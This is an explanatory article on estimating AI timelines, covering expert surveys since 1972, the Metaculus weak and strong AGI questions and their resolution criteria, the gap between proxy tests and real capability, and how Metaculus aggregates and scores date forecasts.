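# Using forecasting questions and surveys of automatable jobs to estimate AI timelines

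## What forecasters anchor on, and why

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the dates by which artificial intelligence reaches some stated capability. Often the capability is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means roughly AI that matches people across a broad range of work, though authors define it differently and the dates move with the definition. Officials, investors and the heads of AI laboratories all make plans that depend on the answer, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out. (Theirs is a review for the research organization RAND; language models drafted most of its prose and the researchers checked it.)

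No accepted theory of intelligence predicts when human-level AI will arrive, so forecasters start from a piece of evidence, called an anchor, and adjust from there. Many start from forecasting questions with written resolution criteria, or from surveys about which tasks and occupations machines can or will be able to perform. Others start from trends in the length of tasks that AI systems complete, or in the computing power used to train them. Forecasters began using the questions and job surveys because asking experts directly for a date gives answers that are very hard to check.

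### Reading a timeline

The obvious method does at least produce a simple example. In 2012 and 2013 two philosophers asked four groups of experts by what year they would see a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability that "high-level machine intelligence" exists. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, defined this as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median answers were:

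| By the end of | Probability that it exists |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 10% |
| 2040 | 50% |
| 2075 | 90% |

These probabilities are cumulative, so each one covers all the years up to the date beside it. The forecast gives a 10% chance of arrival by 2022, 50% by 2040 (the median), and 90% by 2075. That puts 40% on the years between 2022 and 2040, another 40% on 2040 to 2075, and 10% on later or never. Quoting only the median leaves out the 10% chance of arrival by 2022, a date that has already passed, and the 10% chance of no arrival by 2075. The lack of arrival by 2022 doesn't refute the forecast, which gave that outcome a 90% chance.

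"Median" has two meanings here. A respondent's own median is the year they gave for a 50% chance. The 2040 in the table is the median of those years across respondents. The mean of those years was 2081, because respondents could choose years as late as 5000 but none before the present, so a few very late answers raised it. Müller and Bostrom also excluded anyone who answered "never". At the 90% mark, 28 of the 170 respondents did so, and counting them as later than every date would make the table's 2075 later.

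### Forty years of asking

Researchers had polled one another on this long before 2012. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list from a research project on the future of AI, goes back to a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, which the AI researcher Donald Michie reported the following year. Their estimates for human-level AI split roughly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50, according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*. (Müller and Bostrom reprint the results as percentages, but the figures add up to 62, so they are more likely head counts.) The median respondent thus expected human-level AI around 2022, which is hard to reconcile with the common belief that early AI researchers all thought it was close. In 2006, at a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of those voting said that machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect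 of human intelligence, and another 41% said never. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a 2009 conference for researchers who work directly on general AI. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, their median estimates gave a 10% chance by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075 that a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for human in conversation. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, polled 35 people at another conference and got a 50% chance by 2050. Later surveys include Müller and Bostrom's, with 170 respondents, and, from 2016, the much larger AI Impacts surveys of published AI researchers.

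The 2009 survey and Müller and Bostrom's both produced the dates 2040 and 2075, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because the samples had a good deal in common. The largest of Müller and Bostrom's four groups, 72 of the 170, came from two AGI conferences in Oxford that the pair had organized or hosted, and its median was 2040. The medians for the other groups were 2048 for attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 for both members of the Greek AI association and the most cited authors in the field. Only 29 of the 100 top authors and about a tenth of the Greek association replied. AI Impacts gives two reasons to expect early dates from people who work on AGI: optimists are more likely to take up the work, and people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. But these people presumably also know the most about the problem,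 so one can't simply discard their answers.

### Why nobody can mark the answers

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) lists conditions, drawn from the psychology of expertise, under which experts tend to judge well. Experts do better when the task repeats, the problem can be broken into smaller parts, objective analysis is possible, and, most importantly, they get feedback soon. Predicting when human-level AI will arrive meets almost none of these conditions. No such machine has ever existed, and an expert who names a year may wait decades to find out whether she was right.

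Armstrong and Sotala then looked at 95 published predictions, 62 from experts and 33 from non-experts. Of the expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years after the time of writing, as did 13 (39%) of the non-expert ones. Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. The pair concluded that expertise made no visible difference. However, 95 predictions is a small sample for that conclusion, and Armstrong alone reduced each one to a single year, taking the midpoint of a range and making a judgment call on phrases like "during this century". They themselves call the experts' preference for 16 to 25 years weak evidence. They also tested the popular jibe that AI researchers expect AI just in time to save them from dying, and found it wrong, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

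Waiting would not be enough to settle these forecasts, because someone would still have to judge whether the predicted machine had arrived. Michie's respondents dated a computing system with "intelligence at adult human level". Other surveys in the AI Impacts list asked about machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain" or about the Turing test, and most didn't specify whether the machine had to be as cheap as a person. Müller and Bostrom thought "human-level" was too elusive, so they coined a new term for a machine that could do "most human professions" at least as well as a "typical human". One expert still replied that they could not say what a "typical human" is. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that "most human professions" was also ambiguous, since it could mean most of the entries on a list of professions or the professions in which most people work. A machine that could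 do only the few dozen most common jobs might meet the second definition but not the first.

### The respectable anchor and the other one

The cluster of predictions at 16 to 25 years may reflect anchoring bias, a different sense of "anchor" that means adjusting too little from a starting number, even an irrelevant one. *The Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic*, a teaching page from the University of New South Wales, describes how people often estimate by taking an initial value and adjusting it until they reach an answer. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects and then asked them about the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 45% among subjects who saw the wheel stop at 65 and 25% among those who saw it stop at 10. A customary "twenty years or so" could influence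 AI forecasters in the same way, although the clustering alone cannot establish that.

Writers on timelines usually use "anchor" to mean a piece of evidence. The number on the wheel in the anchoring experiment wasn't evidence, because it was unrelated to the membership of the United Nations. A survey median is, since the respondents would presumably have given later dates had they known of some large obstacle. But a median can also bias a forecast as the wheel's number did. Suppose a forecaster today starts from Müller and Bostrom's 2040, reviews everything that has happened in AI since 2013, and ends up at 2039. Starting at 2040 was reasonable, but the forecaster needs a reason for moving only one year, other than having started there.

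### Swapping the question for one with an answer

Alan Turing ran into the definition problem in 1950, at the start of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. If ordinary usage fixed what "machine" and "think" mean, he observed, a Gallup poll would decide whether machines can think. He called this absurd and asked instead whether a machine could pass for a person in a game of written questions and answers.

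A resolvable question replaces the capability the forecaster really cares about with a proxy, an event that can be checked. The question's writer describes that event in resolution criteria, the conditions under which a third party can later decide the answer. The best-known examples for general AI are on the forecasting website Metaculus. Armstrong and Sotala recommended rewriting as many AI predictions as possible in a checkable form. In their view, the futurist Ray Kurzweil's claim that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 needed no rewriting, whereas readers of a prediction of an "Omega point" in 2040 would have to return to the text to find out what would count as one. Even Kurzweil's claim leaves some details unspecified, such as who the judges are and how long they get to talk to the machine.

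A proxy may be reached earlier or later than the capability it stands for, as some of the AGI-09 respondents pointed out. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) asked them when AI would reach several milestones, including solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, passing the Turing test and doing Nobel-quality science. One expert warned that a machine might pass a third-grade exam through advances in language processing without being as intelligent as a third-grader. In that case, a forecaster who used the exam as a proxy would get a date that was too early. Others thought the Turing test might be harder than Nobel-quality science, because the machine would have to fake human quirks and hide its superior abilities. If so, using the Turing test as a proxy would give a date that was too late.

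Sarma and colleagues expect errors to be mostly on the early side. They argue that checkable criteria narrow what an AI has to do, which makes the criteria easier to meet and would help explain why forecasting platforms give earlier dates than expert surveys. This seems right for criteria that only leave out parts of the capability, but it doesn't hold for criteria that add a requirement of their own, as the Turing test does. One therefore has to read each question to judge whether its error is likely to be early or late.

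### Asking about work

The other way to avoid asking about "human-level" AI is to ask about the work that people do. Respondents may have no shared idea of general intelligence, but they have some idea of what a lawyer or a truck driver does. Müller and Bostrom partly did this by asking about "most human professions". Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, went further and asked attendees of three AI conferences in 2018 about tasks, which they defined as everything that people currently get paid to do. Asking about tasks differs from asking about jobs because a job consists of many tasks, so AI might do half of what a lawyer does without replacing any lawyers. The median respondent thought that AI could feasibly do 21.5% of such tasks already, and would be able to do 40% in five years and 60% in ten.

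To get a timeline, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked respondents when AI would be able to do given shares of tasks at least as well as a typical human. For each of several shares, respondents estimated the number of years until there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of this. The median estimate for a 50% chance was 25 years for 90% of tasks and 50 years for 99%, so going from 90% to 99% accounted for about half of the wait.

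Answers of this kind are more concrete than a date for human-level AI, but they still need checking. Even the 21.5%, which concerned the present, was an impression, since measuring a share of all paid tasks requires a list of them and a rule for weighting long tasks against short ones. For the list, researchers in the United States usually use O*NET, the Department of Labor's database of occupations and the tasks and abilities each involves. They can then ask people or AI models to rate the work entry by entry.

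### One translator, four questions

"Can AI do this job?" still runs several things together. Take a translator.

Capability is whether some system can translate a document, such as a commercial contract, as well as a professional. A blind comparison of finished translations could settle this. Feasibility is whether machines could do the translator's whole job, which also includes asking the client what an ambiguous clause means, matching the wording of earlier contracts and catching errors in the original. Many surveys also require the machine to be cheaper. Adoption is whether agencies, courts and publishers use the machines. Employment is how many people make a living as translators.

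The AI Impacts surveys tell respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" because the two can happen at different times. A court might insist on a human translator for years after a machine could do the work. Adoption can also come before a machine can do the whole job, as when an agency has a machine write the first draft and keeps a person to check it. Employment may or may not then fall. If the checker gets through three times as many pages, the same orders need a third as many translators, but if cheaper translation also triples the orders, the agency keeps everyone.

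Sarma and colleagues distinguish between a capability existing, its deployment, and its effects on society. Nobody knows how long the gaps between these stages will last. The paper cites research on American factories, where sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after electricity was first adopted. It also notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Software spreads faster than electrical wiring, but many people can try a chatbot long before a court dismisses its translators. Sarma and colleagues therefore say that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct.

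## Writing a question that can settle whether general AI has arrived

Since 2020 Metaculus has had two questions open about when general AI will arrive. Each lists four tests that a single system has to pass. Forecasters call them the weak and strong AGI questions, after the difficulty of the tests. In late October 2026 the median forecast was September 2027 for the weak question and November 2030 for the strong one. These are forecasts of when a system will pass the tests, and whether they also date the arrival of general AI depends on the exact resolution criteria.

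### The weak question

A Metaculus user, Anthony (2020), opened *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* on 18 January 2020. A copy from March 2023, under the title *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), has the criteria in full. One system must:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the standard needed for the Loebner Silver Prize, an award in a contest for chatbots
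- score 90% or more on a Winograd-type test, which checks common sense by asking what a pronoun refers to (if the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big, what is too big?)
- match the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working only from images of the pages
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the ordinary controls, and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play

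The system must also be "unified", which rules out four separate programs packaged together. For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress during the game. A public demonstration settles the question, as does a credible statement by the developers that their system can do all this. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote.

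The site once listed these four criteria under the title *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?* The question now has a more modest title, with nearly the same criteria.

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, counted three of the four requirements as met, according to *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), an account of his post by the news aggregator Blockchain.News. He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd test and GPT-4 with the SAT, leaving only the Atari game. The aggregator warns that independent confirmation varies.

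His claim about the SAT is well supported. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800, above the 600 that the criterion gives as the 75th percentile for 2016. On the Winograd test, OpenAI's published scores for GPT-3 fell just short of 90%, but later models have passed that mark, so the credit should go to one of them. The remaining doubt about both tests is contamination. *Long list of AI questions*, a collection of possible forecasting questions, warns that GPT-4 may have seen benchmark questions, or close variants of them, in training. If it did, its scores would be poor evidence of reasoning.

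In the March 2023 copy of the question, the SAT criterion required the system to have fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. Later wording drops this limit. Developers seldom publish what they train on, so hardly anyone outside a laboratory could have checked whether a system met the limit. Without it, the criterion is easier to judge, but a pass is weaker evidence of mathematical ability.

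The *Montezuma's Revenge* requirement is harder to mark as met. Specialized game-playing programs explored all the game's rooms years ago, but they needed far more than 100 hours of play, and the best-known one relied on jumping back to saved positions. They also couldn't explain an SAT answer, so they would fail the "unified" clause. A general chatbot could explain the answer, but it has probably read walkthroughs of the game, and the criteria don't specify whether that still counts as learning from the screen. To settle this, a laboratory would have to test its flagship model on this 1980s game and publish the result, which it has no obvious reason to do.

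The "unified" clause is also open to interpretation. A developer could train one neural network on exactly these four tasks, which would literally be a single system but might be good at very little else. If a chatbot instead writes and trains a separate game-playing program, then reports on how the game is going, one judge might call that a general system using a tool, and another might call it two systems. In Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a play-money prediction market, one trader gave the video game and the "unified" requirement as the reasons for betting against.

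The official date will be the day someone first publicly described the winning system's abilities, even if the verdict comes much later. This may explain why the October 2026 forecast, whose lower quartile was 23 September 2026, had about a quarter of its probability on dates already past. Some forecasters presumably believed that a good enough system was already out but unconfirmed, although others may just have neglected to update.

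### A prize that nobody can win

The Turing test criterion refers to a contest that no longer exists. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, an online essay about the Metaculus question, reconstructs how the contest worked up to 2018. In the finals, four judges questioned four bots and four humans over four rounds. In each round, a judge had 25 minutes with one bot and one human, and a bot needed to fool half the judges to win silver. The organizers ran the 2019 contest without judges and then stopped holding it. That last contest took place before the Metaculus question opened.

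No bot came close. The organizers chose the finalists by asking each entrant 20 fixed questions and marking the answers, which appear in *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts* (Martin, 2018). When asked whether it consented to the conversation being recorded, the bot Aidan replied "really, tell me more" and scored zero.

In September 2021 a Metaculus user posted the question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), and five people made forecasts. Metaculus resolved the question as "Ambiguous" a month later.

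Metaculus administrators kept the weak AGI question's criterion usable by reinterpreting it. They noticed from old transcripts that Loebner judges had asked the bots Winograd-type questions, so they took the criterion to mean an adversarial test, in which "reasonably well informed judges" try to expose the machine. Any comparable contest could now count. However, the interpretation doesn't specify how long the conversation must last, how many judges there must be or how many of them the machine has to fool.

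There is plenty of evidence from shorter tests. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a game in which over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a language model. They identified their partner correctly 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when it was a bot. In an experiment by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, an interrogator talked to a human and an AI side by side for five minutes and then judged which was human. According to *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses the transcripts, 284 people each took part in eight rounds. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of its rounds.

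Mollick counts this as equivalent to the Loebner test. That is doubtful on the administrators' interpretation, because the interrogators were ordinary participants and had five minutes instead of 25. *Who are you?* points out that the five minutes come from Turing's prediction about machines around the year 2000, not from his criterion. In support of Mollick's view, people in Jones and Bergen's data who reported knowing more about language models were not consistently better at spotting them, so well-informed judges may matter less than the administrators supposed. But reporting knowledge on a survey is very different from preparing to catch out a bot. The Loebner essay's main argument is that once a judge finds a weak point, every later question can target it, and 25 minutes give the judge plenty of time to do that. The essay predates GPT-4.5, so its low assessment of current systems is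 out of date, but this argument about the format still applies.

Some obvious ways to identify a bot have little to do with its ability. Steve Worswick, who built the bot that won bronze in 2018, observed that a bot which knows the exact population of Norway seems less human than one that has "no idea". Commercial chatbots also refuse certain requests in a recognizable style, so a judge could identify one by asking how to make a chemical weapon. A developer could probably train both habits away, but the question requires an actual system that passes, not just the ability to build one.

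The missing piece seems to be a published test about as long as the Loebner test, with briefed judges. Forecasters were split on whether one would come soon. Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* drew 791 forecasters and stood at 60% in December 2024, when it had closed but not yet been resolved.

### The strong question

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes on AI forecasting, opened *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* on Metaculus in August 2020. Manifold's market of the same name copies its criteria. The criteria include the "unified" clause, but the tests are harder than the weak question's, and the standard is what "at least some humans" can do rather than what a typical college-educated person can do.

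The Turing test lasts two hours and allows images and audio as well as text. The judges are instructed to ask difficult questions and identify the machine. The system must pass "reliably", although under the same paragraph a single demonstration is enough. Results from five-minute tests are weak evidence of how a system would do in this one, because a judge with two hours can return to an earlier remark, set a long puzzle, or send a photograph and ask about it later.

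A later Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), is an example of a careful version. The judges and human participants all need expert knowledge of how AI systems fail, and the participants must do their best to prove that they are human. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. The pass mark is low, but the test is expensive because it requires a group of AI experts for hours. In October 2025 the median forecast for a pass was May 2029.

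The second test is to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people. The system may use any suitable robot body. This is the only criterion in either question that software can't meet alone, and no system seems to have met it publicly. The main obstacle is probably that current systems aren't capable enough.

The criterion tests broad knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that covers 57 subjects. The system must average 90% and score at least 75% in every subject. Leading models have averaged around 90% since 2024. The 75% minimum is harder to verify because developers rarely publish scores by subject. The dataset's answer key also contains mistakes, many of them in a few subjects such as virology, so a model can lose marks for correct answers.

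For programming, the system must solve 90% of the interview-level problems in a benchmark called APPS at the first attempt. *Long list of AI questions*, written after the release of GPT-4, still listed 30% as a milestone worth forecasting. AI systems have become much better at programming since then, but developers now report results on newer benchmarks, so the lack of a reported APPS score is more likely to be the obstacle than a lack of ability.

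So the robot requirement is unmet because AI systems can't yet do the task, while the knowledge and programming requirements are unmet mostly because no one has published the scores. Both reasons may apply to the two-hour conversation.

### The same tests in a tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, generalists chosen for their accuracy in earlier tournaments. Rose Hadshar and the institute report that forecasters were asked for the date of "advanced AI", again defined by four tests for a unified system. The tests combine those in the two Metaculus questions, with the video game in place of the model car.

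| | Weak question | Strong question | 2022 tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Loebner-type Turing test | Two-hour adversarial Turing test | Two-hour adversarial Turing test |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Winograd test, SAT mathematics | MMLU | Questions across diverse fields |
| Programming | None | APPS | APPS |
| Acting | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Model car | *Montezuma's Revenge* |
| Median at the end of October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | 2046 (experts), 2060 (superforecasters) |

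The superforecasters' median date in the tournament was 20 years later than the strong question's date, although a video game is surely no harder than a robot that builds model cars. Who is answering can evidently affect the date more than a whole criterion does. But the groups were small, with 32 to 34 superforecasters and about two dozen experts.

The definition also matters a great deal when similar people answer. In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters gave a median probability of 13% for AGI by 2070, where AGI meant cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labor or would transform the world about as much. The superforecasters in the tournament had given a 50% chance that a system would pass the four tests by 2060. The survey had no prizes for accuracy, and more people answered it, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Even so, a drop from 50% to 13% despite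 ten extra years is hard to explain unless most of them thought a system could pass all four tests and still be far from replacing human workers.

### Too early and too late

A proxy can fail when a system passes the tests without having the capability. All the tests in both Metaculus questions are short, and even the conversation lasts only two hours. An office job involves projects that last for weeks, colleagues who change their minds and mistakes that surface a month later, so a system could meet every criterion and still be useless at it.

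Another Metaculus question has the same weakness. It concerns an AI that could, on request, build a programming system capable of writing a speech-recognition system "from scratch". According to the background text, such an AI could presumably improve itself. Some forecasters think an ordinary coding assistant already qualifies, because it can download public recordings and run a standard training script. Others take "from scratch" to require a new design. Forecasters may therefore be predicting different events.

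Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* give a 76% chance that whatever system resolves the strong question won't deserve to be called AGI. But only a handful of people have traded in this market, and its creator will resolve it based on whether he feels comfortable calling the system AGI.

A proxy can also fail when the capability exists but the tests remain unmet. Both Metaculus questions would stay open if a laboratory had an AI that did all the work of a research department but had never assembled a physical object, declined to pretend to be human, and had never been asked to play *Montezuma's Revenge*.

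The size of this delay depends on how the tests combine. Because a system has to pass all of them, the date of success is the date of the slowest one, and the probability of success by any year can't exceed the probability for the hardest test alone. Take a forecaster who cares about office work and has the following (invented) beliefs about the strong question:

| By the end of | Conversation, knowledge and programming tests passed | Model car assembled, given that the other tests are passed | All four |
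|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| 2030 | 70% | 50% | 35% |
| 2033 | 85% | 75% | 64% |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the two before it. The forecaster's median is the end of 2028 for the three software tests and around the middle of 2032 for all four, if the probability rises evenly between the last two rows. The model car test therefore adds three and a half years to a timeline for office work, which doesn't require that skill. Any wait for someone to run the tests and publish the results would add further delay. The video game in the weak question has the same effect for a forecaster interested in research.

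The delay depends mostly on the middle column. If AI that can do research would quickly solve robotics as well, the figures in that column should be close to 100% and the delay nearly disappears. A commenter on the Loebner essay made this argument about the Turing test, saying that full automation of AI research would soon lead to a silver-medal bot. It seems plausible that a bot could soon have the ability to pass, but I'm less sure that one would soon take the test, because a developer would still have to want to enter it.

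Adding or subtracting a fixed number of years can't correct for both failures. A forecaster who worries about jobs might think that the conversation and exam criteria make the strong question's date too early and that the robot criterion makes it too late. These errors could cancel out, but only by luck.

### Easy to judge or worth judging

Forecasting questions tend to become harder to settle as they get closer to what matters. Question writers choose tests like the SAT because anyone can look up a score. Whether AI can replace an office worker is closer to what people want to know, but two honest judges could disagree about the answer for years.

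Even precise questions sometimes fail. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) estimate that Metaculus annuls about 8% of its questions, meaning that it cancels them without an answer. They built a system in which language models write questions and other models remove those that are ambiguous, trivial or hard to check. After this filtering and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 of 14,073 drafts remained. A human forecaster checked 100 of these and annulled three because the sources needed to answer them were unavailable, one of them because of a US government shutdown. These questions only had to last about three months. The risk of losing a source is greater for the weak AGI question, which is due to close in 2200 and has already lost one.

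Requiring questions to be checkable also limits their subjects. The questions that passed the filters are mostly about regulation, markets, court cases and diplomacy, where an official announcement or a published statistic provides the answer. Much of this is because the questions were seeded with news articles and company forecasts, but a question about general intelligence would have had difficulty passing the filters anyway.

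One remedy is to let a person judge whether AGI has arrived. The 2022 tournament also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that he would by 2050, and experts gave 45.5%. Bostrom can consider all the evidence, including abilities that no one thought to list in 2022, so the question doesn't depend on a benchmark that may become outdated. But forecasters have to predict Bostrom's judgment, and the forecasts run to 2100, when he would be 127 and probably no longer alive to give it.

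A panel is less fragile than a single judge, and both Metaculus questions provide for a small one as a backup. Its weakness is the choice of members. When the Manifold market on weak AGI left the decision to agreement among "industry experts", one user refused to bet because they considered such experts biased. AI companies do have a financial stake in what gets called "AGI". It helps to name the panel in advance, include people with no stake and publish the panel's reasons. When no outside fact will ever settle a question, some tournaments ask forecasters to predict a later panel's opinion, which is called intersubjective resolution.

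Another remedy is for Metaculus to ask about the conversation, the exams, the programming and the robot separately. A reader interested in office work could then ignore the robot, and everyone could see which test was delaying the combined result. The site already has something similar for the Turing test. It also has questions that link a proxy to the capability it stands for, such as how long AGI will take to arrive after an AI passes a silver-medal Turing test. In October 2025 the median answer was 1.3 years, though from only 41 forecasters. Such questions turn the gap between proxy and capability into an explicit estimate that others can dispute, but they still need a definition of AGI.

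Forecasters can also ask about nearer milestones and find out sooner whether they were right. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) covers predictions that its author made in January 2026 for the rest of that year. By early March, her forecast for the length of software tasks that AI could complete half the time already looked too low. She had also predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal. Within months she decided that this prediction had clearly failed, but when she went back to score it, she found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed. The question covered less than a year and she had written it herself, yet its wording still left room for doubt. She was able to discover the problem and fix the wording for next time, which nobody can do with a question that stays open until general AI arrives.

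## How individual forecasts are combined, scored and read as a date

Neither of Metaculus' AGI questions has resolved, so people quote the median date the site publishes. In June 2026, according to Metaculus, about 1,700 people had made forecasts on the weak question and 1,900 on the strong one. The median's value as an anchor depends on how the site combines these forecasts into one date and on whether the forecasters have any reason to be accurate.

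### From many curves to one date

A forecaster on a date question enters a probability distribution rather than a single year. According to Metaculus, she builds it from up to five bell-shaped curves and sets the weight of each. Someone who thinks that general AI will come either by 2029 or not for decades can therefore give her distribution two peaks. The weak question's range runs from March 2020 to January 2200, but both ends are open, so she can put probability outside it. Probability beyond 2200 covers both a very late arrival and no arrival at all.

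Each forecast stands until its owner changes or withdraws it. Metaculus combines the standing forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones, and publishes the median of the result. A copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) from 18 July 2025 gives these figures:

| Date | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | 0.1% |
| 28 December 2025 | 25% |
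| 2 May 2027 | 50% |
| 9 May 2030 | 75% |
| January 2200 | 98.5% |

The missing 1.5% of the probability lies beyond 2200. Müller and Bostrom left out respondents who answered "never", but Metaculus includes this probability when it calculates the median. Dropping it here would move the median only about two weeks earlier.

A median can also move when nobody changes their mind. In an example on the site, three people give an event chances of 80%, 60% and 20%, so the median is 60%. If the person who said 60% withdraws, the median falls to 50%, halfway between the two remaining forecasts.

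Metaculus hides the combined forecast when a question first opens, because early predictions might bias later ones. But nearly all of the 1,700 forecasters on a question that opened in January 2020 joined later and could see the median before choosing a date. Anyone who started from the median and adjusted too little (anchoring bias again) added little information, so the 1,700 forecasts are not all independent.

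### What a good forecast earns

Suppose a site simply awarded forecasters the probability they had given to whatever happened. Someone asked whether a fair die will land on six would then do better, on average, by answering 5% than by answering the true 17%. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses this example to explain why the site needs a "proper" scoring rule, meaning one under which people get their best average score by reporting what they believe. Its scores use the logarithm of the probability, which is proper. For a date question the formula is:

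Baseline score = 100 × [ln(density at the actual date) − ln(baseline)] ÷ 2

The density is the height of the forecaster's curve, scaled so that a flat curve across the whole range has a height of 1. The baseline is the height of an uninformed forecast. If both ends of the range are open, the baseline is 0.9, because an uninformed forecast puts 5% of its probability beyond each end.

On an invented question with a range of 20 years, a forecaster who spread 18% evenly over the year in which the event happens has a density of 0.18 × 20 = 3.6, which is four times the baseline, and scores +69. One who put 2% on that year has a density of 0.4 and scores −41. Only the density at the actual date counts, so a forecaster gets no credit for a tall peak one year away. Metaculus also considered "global" scores, which depend on the whole curve and reward near misses.

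A second measure, the Peer score, compares a forecaster with everyone else on the question:

Peer score = 100 × [ln(own density) − average of ln(density) among the others]

Metaculus seems to halve this as well for date questions, since its published maximum of 408 points fits the formula only with the halving. The first forecaster in the example would then beat the second by 110 points.

Metaculus averages these single-moment scores over the time between a question's opening and its scheduled close. If the event happens early, every remaining day is scored as zero.

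The zeros for the time after an early resolution stop people from gaming the question, even though they look unfair. Metaculus gives the example of Alex, who has a 20% chance of being fired at this week's review and, if that goes well, a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. If scoring stopped on the day of the firing, Alex could answer 99% this week and 5% from then on. The 99% answer would determine the whole score if the firing came this week, but would count for only one week out of 52 if it didn't. This strategy would average +68 points, against +36 for honest answers. With the zeros included, honest answers average +56 and the strategy averages +48.

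The AGI questions have the same structure, because they can resolve early only if the AI arrives early, but they stay open until 2200. Suppose a qualifying system is announced on 23 June 2028, the median forecast for the weak question as of June 2026. A forecaster who had held the best curve the site allows since January 2020 would score +183 points for 8.4 years and zero for the other 171.5, an average of about 9. A perfect forecaster who joined in June 2026 would get 2. One who joined then and had twice the other forecasters' probability density at the right date would beat them by 0.4 of a point.

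So forecasters still get their best expected score under this rule by reporting what they believe, but extra effort improves that score very little. Those who want to climb the rankings can gain more by spending their time elsewhere.

The questions' pages also list a "spot scoring time", which for the weak question is 20 January 2020, two days after it opened. Metaculus defines a spot score as one that uses only the forecast in place at a single moment, normally when the site first reveals the combined forecast. The weak question's spot score could therefore reward only people who forecast in the first two days, so it gives nobody a reason to update today. The ordinary score still counts forecasts made after that.

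The forecasts may be good despite the poor incentives. The strong question had more than 650 comments by June 2026, and people who argue about a question at such length presumably care about the answer. But the site's scoring is not a reason to trust the AGI median, though it could reasonably be one for a question about next month's inflation figures.

### Old forecasts and locked-up money

Some people forecast once and never return because they have so little to gain. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* says that some forecasts "grow stale" and introduces a button for renewing a forecast without changing it. In June 2025, Metaculus also announced changes to how it automatically withdraws predictions.

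Stale forecasts pull an AGI median towards earlier dates. Someone who in 2022 put 40% on the years 2023 to 2025, and hasn't updated since, still has that 40% on years that have already passed, while a forecaster who had kept up would have moved it to later years. Giving recent forecasts more weight reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. One diligent forecaster can't do much about it either. *Analysing individual contributions to the Metaculus* found that a single forecast moves the combined forecast less when there are hundreds of others.

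Prediction markets deal with staleness better, since anyone who spots an outdated price can profit by trading against it. But unlike Metaculus forecasters, traders have to tie up money, which is a problem over long periods. Suppose a contract pays $1 at the end of 2035 if general AI has arrived, and savings earn 4% a year. A dollar nine years away is worth about 70 cents today, so a trader who believes there is a 60% chance should pay at most 42 cents. A contract that pays $1 if AI has *not* arrived is worth 28 cents to her. Since the two prices add up to $1, it costs that little only when the first contract costs at least 72 cents. If the first contract costs between 42 and 72 cents, she has no reason to trade either one, and nobody can infer her 60% forecast from the price.

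A market that pays interest on stakes removes most of this gap. Traders can also sell before the market resolves, but then they are betting partly on what the next buyer will think. Play money on a site such as Manifold earns no real interest, but traders still can't use a stake locked up until 2035 for other bets.

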